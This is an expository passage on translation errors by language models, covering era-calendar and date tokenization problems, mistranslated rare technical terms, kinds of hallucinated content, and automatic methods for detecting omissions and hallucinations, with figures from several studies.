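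Converting between calendars takes knowledge as well as arithmetic. Official documents in Japan count years from the start of an emperor's era, so 1992 is Heisei 4. The Heisei era ended on 30 April 2019 and the Reiwa era began the next day, so 2019 has two names. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* that GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and models built for Japanese converted single years almost perfectly. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B did much worse.

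The same models struggled when they had to add ten years to a date and cross into a new era. Several wrote impossible years such as "Heisei 37", which comes from adding ten to Heisei 27 even though the era ended in year 31. A reader can still work out that this means 2025. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* lists a more serious error from a translated history question, where the date became B.C.E. and moved by about two thousand years, and a reader can't recover the original date from the translation.

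### How a model reads digits

A model receives a number as one or more tokens, and models differ in how they split the digits. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) compared how they split dates. Llama 3 and GPT-4o group up to three digits, so 10271606 (27 October 1606) becomes 102, 716 and 06, none of which is a day, month or year. OLMo groups digits in pairs, which keeps the month and day intact. Qwen, Gemma and Llama 2 make each digit a separate token.

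The researchers scored how badly each tokenizer breaks up dates and found that where the score was worse, accuracy on questions about unusual dates fell by up to 10 points. But a worse score doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Qwen's tokenizer scored much worse than Llama 3's, yet Qwen2.5 7B averaged 57.1% on their three tasks and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.3%. Every model they tested recognised the same date in two formats at least 88% of the time.

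Splitting dates into small pieces seems to cause more trouble in some languages than in others. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models questions about dates in five languages. In well-supported languages such as English and German, the models often coped with years split into single digits. In Hausa, a West African language with little text on the web, the splitting predicted failure better than anything else they measured. Gemma 3 breaks even the month name "Oktoba" into three pieces. The study tested question answering, not translation, but a model has to read the date in both tasks.

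### Rare terms in Galen's Greek

Like a name, a technical term has few right translations, and a wrong one may look fine to anyone but a specialist. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) tested this on two works by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. One, *On Mixtures*, is theoretical and has two recent English translations. The other is a collection of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated ten passages of about 215 Greek words from each work. Experts marked the errors without knowing which model had made them.

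Each translation started with a score of 100 and lost 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, per 100 words. A single critical error in a 200-word passage therefore lowered the score by 12.5 points. *On Mixtures* averaged 95.2 with 5 critical errors in total, while the drug recipes averaged 79.9 with 57.

Three of the ten recipe passages contained 86% of those 57 errors. In one of them, GPT-5 made 13 critical errors and scored 0, Claude made 9 and scored 21.8, and Gemini made 4 and scored 65.8. Without the two worst passages, the recipes averaged 91.4, which is close to the score for the theoretical work. So the lack of an earlier translation to learn from wasn't the main problem.

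The researchers measured how rare the vocabulary was as the share of words in each passage that appear fewer than 50 times, or never, in a 10-million-word collection of ancient Greek. The share was 41% and 43% in the two worst passages and at most 24% in the others. Its correlation with the quality score across the ten recipe passages was −0.97, but this falls to −0.71 without the two extreme passages, which leaves only eight data points. The rank correlation across all ten passages still supports the link (−0.88). The study can't show whether quality declines steadily as terms get rarer or collapses past some point.

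Terms for minerals accounted for 20 of the 57 critical errors and terms for plants for 15. Scholars are unsure what some of the Greek terms mean, but many others have a plain English equivalent, such as *elelisphakos* (sage), which the models got wrong. Sometimes the models only transliterated a term, without giving its meaning.

COMET scores reflected almost none of this. The GPT-5 translation that the experts scored at 0 got 73.3 from COMET, while the recipes as a whole averaged 76.3. On *On Mixtures*, where all the translations were fairly good, COMET's scores had no relation to the experts'.

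### Does likely text explain these errors?

Some of these errors fit well with the explanation that language models rely too much on likely text. Suppose a German article is about a local councillor called Michael Schumann. A model that gives too little weight to the source will write "Michael Schumacher", because the racing driver's name is a far more likely continuation of "Michael Schu" in English. Similarly, a rare Greek plant name in one of Galen's recipes gives the model little evidence, and almost any herb is a plausible ingredient, so the model may name the wrong one.

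A model that translates the Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye* as "The Young Holden" doesn't know that the title belongs to that book. The jump in RAGthoven's accuracy when GPT-4o received the Wikidata entry supports this explanation. A preference for likely English doesn't explain the error, because it would lead the model to write "the plot of *The Catcher in the Rye*", which must be one of the more common phrases in writing about novels. Such a preference neither causes nor prevents mistakes with the Chinese unit *yi* (100 million), since "$10 billion" and "$100 billion" are both ordinary English. The result depends on whether the model does the conversion.

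GLM-130B's "2109" for "2019", in the sentence about antelopes, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that over-reliance on likely text causes such errors. The English sentence is about animals that have already returned, so 2019 is far more likely than 2109, and over-reliance on likely text would make this error rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that 2019 is a thousand times more likely, a difference of 6.9 nats. The model would then prefer 2109 only if the evidence from the source favoured the wrong year by more than 6.9 nats, even though the source says 2019.

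Tokenization may be another cause. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes, it splits 2019 into 201 and 9, and 2109 into 210 and 9. GLM-130B's other wrong year, 2808 for 2018, would be 280 and 8 instead of 201 and 8. In both cases the model would have chosen one wrong token and then copied the last digit correctly. The right and wrong tokens look alike to us but have no obvious connection for the model. If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, 2109 has the right digits in the wrong order. Either way, the error looks like a failed copy. Compressing GLM-130B's weights may also have contributed, since it adds small errors to every calculation. Running the same sentence on the uncompressed model, and with other years in place of 2019, would help distinguish these causes.

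A model can also reproduce a translation it has memorised, an extreme form of over-reliance on likely text. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data included FLORES, the Wikipedia-style test set that many translation studies use. Bloomz scored above 60 BLEU on FLORES sentences from several languages into Tamil, but close to zero from English into Tamil on two other collections. It was evidently reproducing the FLORES reference translations from memory.

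Bloomz often recited memorized reference translations even when researchers had reworded the source. The reworded sentences had kept their names, so the researchers tested whether the names were triggering the memory. They replaced the names in about 640 sentences, in six languages, and compared the output with the original reference translations. The score would have stayed the same if Bloomz had kept reciting, but it fell by 5 to 10 BLEU points when they replaced one name and by 10 to 20 when they replaced them all.

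Names seem to matter for recall, but the drop doesn't show that Bloomz followed the new source. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, which is not reported to have trained on FLORES, also fell, by about 5 and 10 points, because a correct translation of the new sentence no longer matches the old reference. Bloomz may have put the new name into the memorised sentence, or it may have failed to recall it and written something worse, and either would lower BLEU. The researchers already have each new name in all six languages, so they could count how many outputs contain the new name, the old one or neither.

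## Invented content

GLM-130B mistranslated the source's 2019 as "2109". Models also hallucinate, adding content that the source does not support at all. PaLM did this when it added that the sealed-off North Korean city has 300,000 inhabitants. Even if the number is accurate, readers will wrongly believe that the German journalist wrote it.

### From repetition loops to a single word

Researchers studying dedicated translation models classified hallucinations by how detached the output was from the source. In a repetition loop, or oscillatory hallucination, the model repeats the same words over and over. Fully detached output is unrelated to the source, and strongly detached output is almost entirely unrelated to it. Vasileva and Sim found that language models often add much less invented text, so they created a "minimally detached" category for translations with only a couple of extra words,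 separate from "partially detached" translations, which contain an invented chunk.

These made-up outputs show the range of invented content in translations of the German leaflet sentence (patients can stop taking the tablets after a week, provided they no longer have a fever).

| Kind | Output |
|---|---|
| Repetition loop | "Patients can stop taking the tablets, the tablets, the tablets, the tablets" |
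| Fully detached | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |
| Strongly detached | "Patients were pleased with the rooms and the breakfast." |
| Partially detached | "Patients can stop taking the tablets after a week, provided they no longer have a fever. They should then see their doctor for a blood test." |
| Minimally detached | "Patients can stop taking the tablets after a week, provided they no longer have a fever or a cough." |

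A reader who knows no German will notice when a translation repeats itself in a loop, and will wonder why a patient leaflet contains a hotel review. But an invented mention of a cough looks normal in a leaflet, and it could keep someone on the tablets for weeks too long.

The sentence about friendly staff comes from a collection of German–English hallucinations by a dedicated translation model. Vasileva and Sim found it there 104 times as the "translation" of unrelated sentences. They suspect that some of the data is synthetic, but other dedicated models also produce the same output for many different source texts.

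Researchers were already labeling small hallucinations before 2026. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues released a set of outputs from dedicated translation models in 18 language directions. According to *OTTAWA* (2024), which uses the set, annotators graded each of the 2,865 examples as having no, small, partial or full hallucination. Vasileva and Sim mainly add that small hallucinations by language models are fluent, on topic and hard to find.

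### How "its" became "North Korea's"

One of Vasileva and Sim's examples is an English sentence about the threat from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". The Dutch translation renders this as "het nucleaire en ballistische raketprogramma van Noord-Korea", replacing "its" with "of North Korea". The translation is otherwise accurate. If the article was about Iran, the translation has the author accusing the wrong country.

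Over-reliance on likely text explains this error well. "Its" fits North Korea and Iran equally well, so the model names the country that appears most often in such sentences. The source does favour naming no country, because an author who wanted to name one would probably have done so. But the Dutch word for "its", *zijn*, also means "his", so a literal translation could sound as if the missiles belonged to a man, which is a small reason to name a country.

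A human translator might name the country for the same reason, after checking the rest of the article. Vasileva and Sim print only the one sentence, so it is unclear whether the model used an article about North Korea to make the sentence clearer or guessed the country from the sentence alone. Translating one sentence at a time makes this kind of error more likely because the model can't see the surrounding text, though translating longer passages leads to more omissions.

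### When an addition is good translation

Translators often add words to help their readers, a practice translation scholars call explicitation. Vasileva and Sim collected examples of explicitation and invention in translations from English into Italian.

| English | What the Italian adds | Does the English support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "NSW government architect" | "New South Wales" in full | Yes |
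| "Biden's DOJ" | "Dipartimento di Giustizia" (Department of Justice) | Yes |
| "keeping our fingers crossed" | "e speriamo" (and we hope) | Yes, it repeats the meaning |
| "Al's was around the corner" | "il negozio di Al" (Al's shop) | Only if Al's is a shop |
| "a view of the sea" | "mozzafiato" (breathtaking) | No |
| "The large, color screen" | "e luminoso" (and bright) | No |

Vasileva and Sim count "Al's shop" as correct, but that depends on the rest of the text, since Al's could also be a bar or the flat of a friend called Al. A useful test is whether someone who had read the whole source would already know what the translation adds. By this test, a translation of an American news story can explain what the DOJ is, because the story's readers already know. Calling the view breathtaking in the hotel description is an invention, because a reader of the English wouldn't know that.

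The model probably added "mozzafiato" ("breathtaking") because "vista mozzafiato sul mare" is a cliché of Italian holiday advertising. The phrase works as advertising, but it is a bad translation because the hotel now promises something it didn't promise in English. Similarly, if a model adds "bright" to the description of a screen, a customer could complain that the screen isn't bright, though the manufacturer never said it was.

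Whether an addition is acceptable also depends on the purpose of the translation. Spelling out an abbreviation helps newspaper readers, but a lawyer comparing two versions of a contract may want the translation to be exactly as vague as the original.

### Why rates from different papers don't compare

Dale and colleagues define hallucination narrowly, as information "completely unrelated to the input", and label omissions separately. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into "instruction detachment" and "source detachment". The first covers output that is in the wrong language or not a translation at all, and the second covers added or omitted content, according to Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*. A model that drops a clause has therefore hallucinated by Wu and colleagues' definition but not by Dale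 and colleagues'.

Vasileva and Sim count refusals, comments and opening phrases such as "Translation into Italian:" in the same scheme as invented content. They checked the lowest-scoring translations from the 2024 WMT evaluation for three target languages, and most of the faulty outputs they found were refusals or explanations.

Automatically measured hallucination rates also depend on the cut-off. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, used an automatic score from 0 to 1 to flag outputs whose meaning was far from the source. One model's hallucination rate was 0.127% with their usual cut-off of 0.5, and 1.067% for the same outputs when they relaxed the cut-off to 0.4.

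### M2M-100 against ChatGPT in 2023

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, made the broadest early count. They tested three sizes of M2M-100 and the compact SMaLL-100 on more than 100 translation directions for repetition loops and detached output, identifying the latter by measuring how little the source contributed to each word. The table gives average rates for 64 directions into or out of English, on Wikipedia-style sentences.

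| Model | Low-resource languages | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL-100 (330 million parameters) | 2.35% | 0.055% | 0.005% |
| M2M-100 (418 million) | 15.20% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100 (1.2 billion) | 12.53% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100 (12 billion) | 11.22% | 0.034% | 0.000% |

Hallucination was practically absent for well-supported languages and common for low-resource ones. A few very bad translation directions pulled up the low-resource averages; for the largest model, the median rate was 2.19%, about a fifth of the mean. In a separate test of translation without English, the 1.2-billion-parameter model hallucinated on nearly half of its translations from Romanian into Armenian and from Afrikaans into Zulu.

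Hallucination was also more common in translation out of English than into it. The rates were 4.11% out of English and 2.29% into English for the 1.2-billion-parameter M2M-100, and 1.02% and 0.22% for SMaLL-100. More than 90% of the hallucinations in the wrong language occurred in translation out of English. Overall, the rates were no higher on Covid-related medical texts than on Wikipedia-style text.

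SMaLL-100 did far better than its size would suggest. Like the larger models, it has a 12-layer encoder to read the source, but it has only three decoder layers to write the translation, compared with their 12. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the weaker decoder has to rely more on the source, and their measurements of how much the source contributed support this. This would be expected if models invent content because they rely too much on likely text. But SMaLL-100's developers also trained it on equal amounts of data for every language direction, which could account for some of the improvement.

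Hallucinations in low-resource languages sometimes came directly from the training data. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text, and different models produced the same toxic text for several unrelated sources. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact copies of this text among the "translations" in the web data behind the models' training sets. As with the hotel sentence, the models had learned an output that was likely whatever the source.

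The comparison with ChatGPT is much more limited. The method for finding detached output needs access to a model's internals, so Guerreiro and colleagues could not measure how often ChatGPT produces it on ordinary text. Instead, they took sentences that all the models translated tolerably, altered them by misspelling words, changing capital letters or adding a common word at the start, and counted how often the translation collapsed.

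ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, with a zero-shot prompt) collapsed on 0.059% of sentences for low-resource languages, 0.183% for medium-resource languages and none for high-resource languages. The largest M2M-100 model collapsed on 0.296%, 0.017% and none, respectively. A few outputs per language are probably enough to produce these differences, so the differences are weak evidence of which model is more robust.

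When ChatGPT failed, it used the wrong language, ran on past the translation, or replied that an English sentence couldn't be translated into Vietnamese. It never got stuck in a loop. By the definitions used here, most of these failures are off-target output, overgeneration or refusals, and few contain invented content. Most of the failures disappeared when the researchers ran the request again.

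### Training a model on its own hallucinations

If a model usually translates a sentence correctly on a second attempt, that attempt can be used as training data. Tang and colleagues did this with ALMA-7B-R, a 7-billion-parameter relative of the ALMA-13B model in the omission experiments. ALMA-7B-R is built on Llama 2 and was trained heavily on translation, so the results apply to language models with extra translation training and not directly to few-shot prompting.

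1. They had the model translate 27 million English news sentences, between 2 and 10 million each into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese.
2. An automatic score flagged about 16,800 of the outputs as hallucinations. Native speakers checked flagged outputs in two languages, and confirmed severe errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones.
3. For each flagged sentence, the model wrote 40 new translations by random sampling, and a second program picked the one closest in meaning to the source.
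4. They trained the model to prefer the new translation over the hallucination. The training sets ranged from 671 pairs for German to 8,349 for Chinese.

Leaving out a weighting term, the training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)] ) − log π(y⁺ | x)

The symbols mean the same as in the training against omission, but y⁺ is now the good translation and y⁻ is the hallucination. The first part rewards the model for making the good translation more likely relative to the hallucination. The second part rewards it for making the good translation likely in absolute terms.

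Both parts are necessary. With the first part alone, hallucinations became rarer in four languages, but in Russian they rose from 186 to 83,836 out of half a million sentences, probably because a ratio can improve while both probabilities fall, so the model can write something else entirely. With the second part alone, the average hallucination rate fell only from 0.127% to 0.078%.

With both, it fell to 0.005%. The table shows the number of hallucinations on a separate set of about half a million sentences before and after training. The 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB translated the same sentences.

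| Target language | NLLB | ALMA-7B-R | After training | Share of ALMA-7B-R's hallucinations that were loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 471 | 179 | 4 | 74.9% |
| German | 732 | 39 | 1 | 76.9% |
| Icelandic | 1,459 | 388 | 35 | 58.2% |
| Russian | 252 | 196 | 0 | 60.7% |
| Chinese | 38,302 | 2,192 | 80 | 86.2% |

Tang and colleagues write that systems based on language models are at higher risk of hallucination, but in their test NLLB hallucinated more often in every language. Even with Chinese excluded, NLLB hallucinated more than three times as often overall.

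The trained model in the table also learned from general translation examples, which limited the drop in its average COMET score to 0.2 points, from 81.8 to 81.6. Training on the hallucination pairs alone lowered the score to 80.8. Hallucinations also fell by 89% in French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data.

These are the most extreme errors, and the improvement is smaller under broader definitions. With the looser cut-off of 0.4, training reduced the rate by about 75%, from 1.067% to 0.271%. Even this cut-off would miss an extra "breathtaking", which barely changes the meaning of a sentence, so the study can't show whether small insertions became rarer.

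Roughly 60% to 80% of the original hallucinations were repetition loops, so loops are not limited to dedicated translation models. ChatGPT may have produced none in 2023 because of its size, its training or the small number of failures in the test.

Few English sentences caused hallucinations in more than one language. In one set of half a million, 202 sentences caused them in Czech and 2,178 in Chinese, but only 17 in both. Tang and colleagues conclude that the source sentences show no strong pattern across languages. But we'd expect only about one shared sentence by chance, so some sentences do seem to be harder in general. Quotation marks significantly raised the risk in Chinese, Czech and Russian, words in capitals in Czech and Russian, and web addresses only in Chinese. None had a clear effect in German or Icelandic.

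The third step of the method may have produced the most useful finding for anyone running a model. For 99.6% of the hallucinations in a development set, at least one of the 40 new attempts passed the automatic check. ALMA-7B-R could evidently translate almost all of these sentences even though its first attempt had failed, as ChatGPT's had on the damaged sentences. Retrying works much less well if the model hasn't learned the language.

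### Dinka and Kanuri

In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems on 2,100 Covid-related sentences in 36 languages. The language models among them were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, all given the same zero-shot prompt. The researchers read some of the English translations from Dinka, a language of South Sudan, and from Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde, both spoken in and around Nigeria.

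| Source language and model | What the source says | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Kanuri, GPT-5.4 | Longer surveillance would need an end date | A remark that people have "ten fingers and ten toes" |
| Fulfulde, GPT-4o | "since you have a fever" | "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." |
| Kanuri, Gemini | Panama has made face masks compulsory outdoors | A sentence about the Panama Papers and tax evasion |
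| Dinka, Gemini | On 19 March, several large cities offered drive-in tests | Many people had tests on the 19th, and "they were all remembered in prayer" |

Invented content was worst in doctor–patient dialogue. When translating it from Dinka or Kanuri, models often invented every line. A doctor relying on such a translation could read fluent English about prayer mats when the patient had described a fever.

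These outputs, more than any others, fit the explanation that the model relies too much on likely text. The model can read a date or a name like "Panama", and it writes likely English around it. Many of the invented passages had religious themes, probably because Bible translations make up much of the text that exists in many small languages. A sentence in Dinka may therefore lead the model to predict scripture.

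In a study by Bansal and colleagues, four people rated 42 of Gemini's translations from Dinka against correct English versions. They found critical errors in 38% to 60% of the sentences, compared with about 7% for Lingala and 2% or less for Hindi. Critical errors include incomprehensible text and misleading mistranslations, so these figures don't measure how often Gemini invented content, and the study gives no separate hallucination rate.

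When translating from English into Nigerian Fulfulde, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead got stuck in loops, one repeating "wadi dum" and the other "ko'e". A model that knows English well but hardly any Fulfulde can understand the source text, though it has few words for the translation.

Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences and 35% of the Kanuri ones into English, often explaining that it didn't know the language well enough. Bansal and colleagues count these refusals as failures, together with hallucinations. But for a medical worker in an emergency, a refusal is much safer than an invented sentence, because the worker then knows to look for an interpreter. A rate that combines the two can make the more careful model look worse. However, Haiku's scores for the languages it did translate were among the lowest.

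At least one alarming output in the study is a mistranslation rather than a hallucination. Gemini translated a Fulfulde sentence about the measures used to quantify mortality as "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." Each part has a counterpart in the source, with "tricks" for "measures" and "inflate" for "quantify". This error may be more dangerous than the hallucination about ten fingers and ten toes, because a reader could believe it.

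Bansal and colleagues tested mostly smaller, cheaper models and switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning, so the strongest models may do better. They also looked for hallucinations only in the language models' output. Google Translate had the best automatic score for translation from Dinka, but they did not check how much of its output was invented.

### Invented Irish words

A model can also invent words. Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency*, had ChatGPT's 4.0 model (apparently GPT-4o) and its Mini version translate three English texts about wind turbines, computer processors and synthetic biology into Irish. They looked for nouns and verbs that do not exist in Irish. The larger model invented 21 (0.86 per 1,000 tokens), and Mini invented 52 (2.14 per 1,000).

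Some of the invented words are quite clever. For "we sequenced", the larger model added a correct past-tense ending to the noun *sraith* (series), making *shraitheamar*, a verb that Irish doesn't have. It also made up *fótamhicreagraf* for "photomicrograph", which has no official Irish term. Others make no sense, such as Mini's *gaothmhoill* for "windmill", which combines the words for "wind" and "delay", presumably because *moill* looks like "mill". Fifteen of the larger model's 21 inventions followed the rules of Irish word formation, compared with 21 of Mini's 52.

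These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose technical texts that were likely to provoke invented words. General news had produced none in a pilot test. Their prompt also told the models to translate every word except names, and they sent a second request whenever an English word remained. A model that lacked the Irish for "nacelle" therefore couldn't comply by leaving it in English, and inventing a word was one of the few options left.

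Castilho and colleagues call these words hallucinations because they don't exist, but the source usually supports their meaning. By the definition used here, *gaothmhoill* is a failed translation of "windmill", not added content. The error is closer to the cases where models got the meaning of a Spanish word right but couldn't produce the word in Marathi. Language models write in pieces of words, so they can always assemble something that looks like the missing term. A learner of Irish may copy the invented word, and Castilho and colleagues worry about the effect on a language with few native speakers.

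### Rates for current models

Wu and colleagues' *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* introduced HalloMTBench, a test of hallucination in translation from English into 11 languages. Four leading models wrote candidate translations, other language models judged them, and human experts checked the results, which left 5,435 examples. The researchers tested 17 models, and Slator reports high hallucination rates across them. These rates will be much higher than those for everyday text because the benchmark is a stress test. They also include wrong-language output and omissions.

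There is less evidence on ordinary documents. *AfriScience-MT* found few additions in translations of scientific documents. Vasileva and Sim found small insertions in 22 of 197 translations from English into Italian (11%). That rate is a poor guide to how often a current model adds a word, because the translations were by language models from 2023 and included only those that professional translators had commented on.

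These counts don't measure how demonstrations affect hallucination, because ChatGPT in 2023 and the models in the 2026 crisis study were all tested without them. Examples from earlier few-shot tests are mixed. Good demonstrations corrected many of the outputs in which Llama 2 had strayed from the source, but mismatched ones led PaLM to write about a debut album that the source never mentioned.

Chatterjee, Li and colleagues mark the exact hallucinated words in *HAT*, a larger collection of about 351,000 examples from 38 language pairs. These labels could make small insertions easier to count, because a researcher can report a single added word, such as "breathtaking", separately from an entirely invented translation.

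## How the errors are detected

Automatic tests can find many translation errors without a reference translation, which users rarely have. The simplest tests take a few lines of code, while the most compute-intensive send every sentence to another language model. The compute-intensive tests often miss errors that simpler ones find, so the best test depends on the type of error.

| Error | Cheapest useful test | What gets past it |
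|---|---|---|
| Refusal, overgeneration | Output length against source length; a search for stock phrases | Short comments in the target language |
| Off-target output | Language identification; counting letters by script | Regional varieties |
| Copying | Words shared with the source or the demonstrations | Single words that look like names |
| Code-switching | Letters from an unexpected script | Foreign words in the same script |
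| Repetition loop | Counting the most repeated phrase | Nothing much, but it finds only loops |
| Entity error | Comparing the numbers and names on both sides | Right numbers attached to the wrong things |
| Omission | Word alignment, looking for unmatched source words | Vague wording |
| Hallucination | Word alignment, looking for unmatched output words | One-word additions |

### Comparing strings

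A language identifier is a small classifier that uses mostly letter sequences to give a probability for each language it covers. Its result should lead to one of three outcomes. If the target language gets more than, say, 80%, the output passes, and if another language does, the output fails. Anything else goes to a person or a slower test, as with "Angela Merkel, Berlin", which is the same in English and German. Running the identifier on each line as well as on the whole document also finds a single English sentence in a German text.

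A program can detect output in the wrong script without a classifier by counting characters, because Unicode, the standard for encoding text, assigns characters to scripts. Individual letters can also distinguish closely related languages. The letters ы and э are used in Russian but not Ukrainian, so a supposedly Ukrainian translation full of ы is in the wrong language. Ukrainian likewise has ї and є, which Russian lacks.

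This test should come before any quality score. COMET has no input for the requested language, so it can give a good Russian translation a high score when the user asked for Ukrainian, as *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* warns.

To find copying, a program lists every run of words that the output shares with the source. For "Der Spiegel reports that the update has brought Bahnverkehr to a standstill", the list is "Der Spiegel", "update" and "Bahnverkehr". The program removes "update" because it is in an English dictionary and "Der Spiegel" because it is on a list of names, which leaves the untranslated word "Bahnverkehr". The program also compares the output with the translations in the demonstrations, but flags only shared runs that are long or make up most of the output, since reusing a term from a demonstration is often right.

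To detect loops, the program counts the most frequent two-word phrase in the output and subtracts the count of the most frequent one in the source. "Patients can stop taking the tablets, the tablets, the tablets, the tablets" contains "the tablets" four times, and no two-word phrase in the German leaflet occurs more than once, so the difference is three. The program subtracts the source count because some sources repeat phrases themselves, such as a song with a refrain. Vasileva and Sim cite an earlier comparison on dedicated translation models in which this kind of count was the worst of the hallucination detectors. That is a fair result for a general detector, but the count is still useful for finding loops and takes very little compute.

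To check numbers, the program extracts them from the source and the translation, converts them to one format and compares the two lists. For GLM-130B's antelope sentence, the source contains 2019, 4,860, 338 and 2018, while the output contains 2018, 4,860, 2109, 338 and 2808. The output lacks 2019, and 2109 and 2808 don't appear in the source, so the test finds both wrong years. The conversion has to handle decimal commas, Chinese and Indian number units, and different calendars, or the program will flag correct translations such as "320 million" for 3.2亿.

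Comparing the list of numbers in the source with the list in the translation doesn't show whether the numbers are in the right places. If a translation swaps the revenue and the profit, the two lists still match. To check names, a program needs a list of accepted forms, such as the ones in Wikidata. Without one, it can only mark the names for someone to check.

### Aligning the words

Source words that an aligner leaves unmatched suggest an omission, and unmatched output words suggest a hallucination. But most aligners assume that the translation is correct. If the output for the leaflet sentence is "The staff were very friendly and helpful", an ordinary aligner will still look for the best match for "staff" and may choose "Patienten".

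*OTTAWA* (2024) describes an aligner that allows for words with no partner at all. To look for hallucinations, it works like this:

1. LaBSE, a network trained to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in many languages, produces a vector for each word on both sides.
2. The program calculates the distance between every source word and every output word.
3. It adds an empty "null" word to the source, at the same distance from every output word. That distance is normally the median of all the distances from step 2.
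4. It finds the cheapest overall matching by optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Every output word has to go somewhere, and the null word can take any number of them.
5. The more output words end up with the null word or without a partner, the higher the hallucination score.

To detect omissions, the program instead puts the null word in the output and matches the source words. The median is a sensible penalty for matching a word to the null word because most pairs of words in two sentences are unrelated. Roughly, the program matches a word to the null word if its best partner is no closer than a typical unrelated word.

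The method needs only the two texts and LaBSE, so it works on the output of a closed model. It also gives separate scores for invented and missing content, which a single similarity score would combine.

### Scoring whole sentences

Other detectors give each translation a single score. The simplest is the cosine similarity between the LaBSE vectors of the source sentence and its translation, which is near 1 when their meanings are close. The score is low if the model outputs a hotel review instead of translating a medical leaflet, but one added adjective hardly changes the vector, so it hardly affects the score.

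The translating model's own probabilities cost nothing extra if the provider returns them. The usual score, which researchers call Seq-Logprob, is the average log-probability per token:

(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎, x)

A low value means that the model assigned its own output a low probability, which is common when the output does not reflect the source. But correct translations can also score low. Dale and colleagues give the one-word input "Kemet.", an ancient name for Egypt, which their model correctly left unchanged, with a score of −2.76. The same model translated "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo", adding a friend who isn't in the source, and that output scored −2.58. Any threshold that flags this error also flags the correct output for "Kemet."

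Source-contribution measures use the model's internal computations. One of them, ALTI, estimates how much the source and the output so far each contributed to the prediction of each output token. A low average contribution from the source suggests a hallucination. ALTIᵀ applies the same calculation in the other direction to estimate how much each source token contributed to the translation. A source token that contributed almost nothing may be missing from the translation.

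Quality estimation models learn from translations that people have rated. BLASER 2.0-QE, for instance, was trained on 123,400 rated translations across 62 language pairs. Such a model predicts how good a translation is, so it may detect an error without indicating what kind it is.

### What HalOmi shows

To compare these detectors, Dale and colleagues had the smallest NLLB model translate in 18 directions, ten of them between English and well-supported languages. They picked some of the translations at random and others because the detectors rated them as suspicious, for a total of between 144 and 197 per direction. A professional translator marked the invented and missing words, and a second translator reviewed the marks.

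The annotators also had to separate hallucination from mistranslation. They asked whether a wrong output word belonged to the same general category as some source word, whether the two were related in meaning, and whether they could think of a plausible explanation of how one led to the other. They counted the word as a hallucination only if the answer to all three questions was no.

The scores below come from *OTTAWA*'s comparison on this data. Each score is the percentage of translation pairs in which the detector correctly ranks the better translation above the worse one. Random guessing would score about 50.

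| Detector | What it needs | Hallucination: all | Well-supported | Low-resource | Omission: all | Well-supported | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | Token probabilities | 79 | 88 | 70 | 56 | 54 | 53 |
| ALTI | Model internals | 75 | 78 | 71 | 48 | 46 | 49 |
| ALTIᵀ | Model internals | 57 | 59 | 57 | 77 | 78 | 73 |
| Attention pattern | Model internals | 53 | 53 | 56 | 70 | 74 | 68 |
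| LaBSE similarity | Both texts | 78 | 89 | 66 | 72 | 76 | 67 |
| BLASER 2.0-QE | Both texts | 83 | 89 | 79 | 74 | 80 | 67 |
| OTTAWA | Both texts | 79 | 91 | 67 | 79 | 81 | 76 |

("All" includes translation between Spanish and Yoruba, which NLLB had not trained on directly. Dale and colleagues give LaBSE only 64 for omission.)

The model's own probabilities detect hallucinations quite well but are little better than guessing for omissions. This fits the earlier account of omission, in which ending a sentence early is often a likely choice for the model. ALTI and ALTIᵀ have nearly opposite strengths, each good at detecting one error and useless for the other. When only the source and translation are available, BLASER is the best choice for hallucinations and OTTAWA for omissions.

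OTTAWA's null word helps only with hallucinations. An ordinary optimal-transport aligner using the same LaBSE vectors scored 72 for detecting hallucinations and 79 for detecting omissions. Omissions in HalOmi often occur because the translation stops early, and the words it does contain are easy to align.

Detectors work much better on well-supported languages, particularly if they depend on another model. An entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, did well on several well-supported language pairs but was close to guessing on most low-resource ones, presumably because it was trained on too little text in those languages. Detection is therefore least reliable for the languages that are translated worst.

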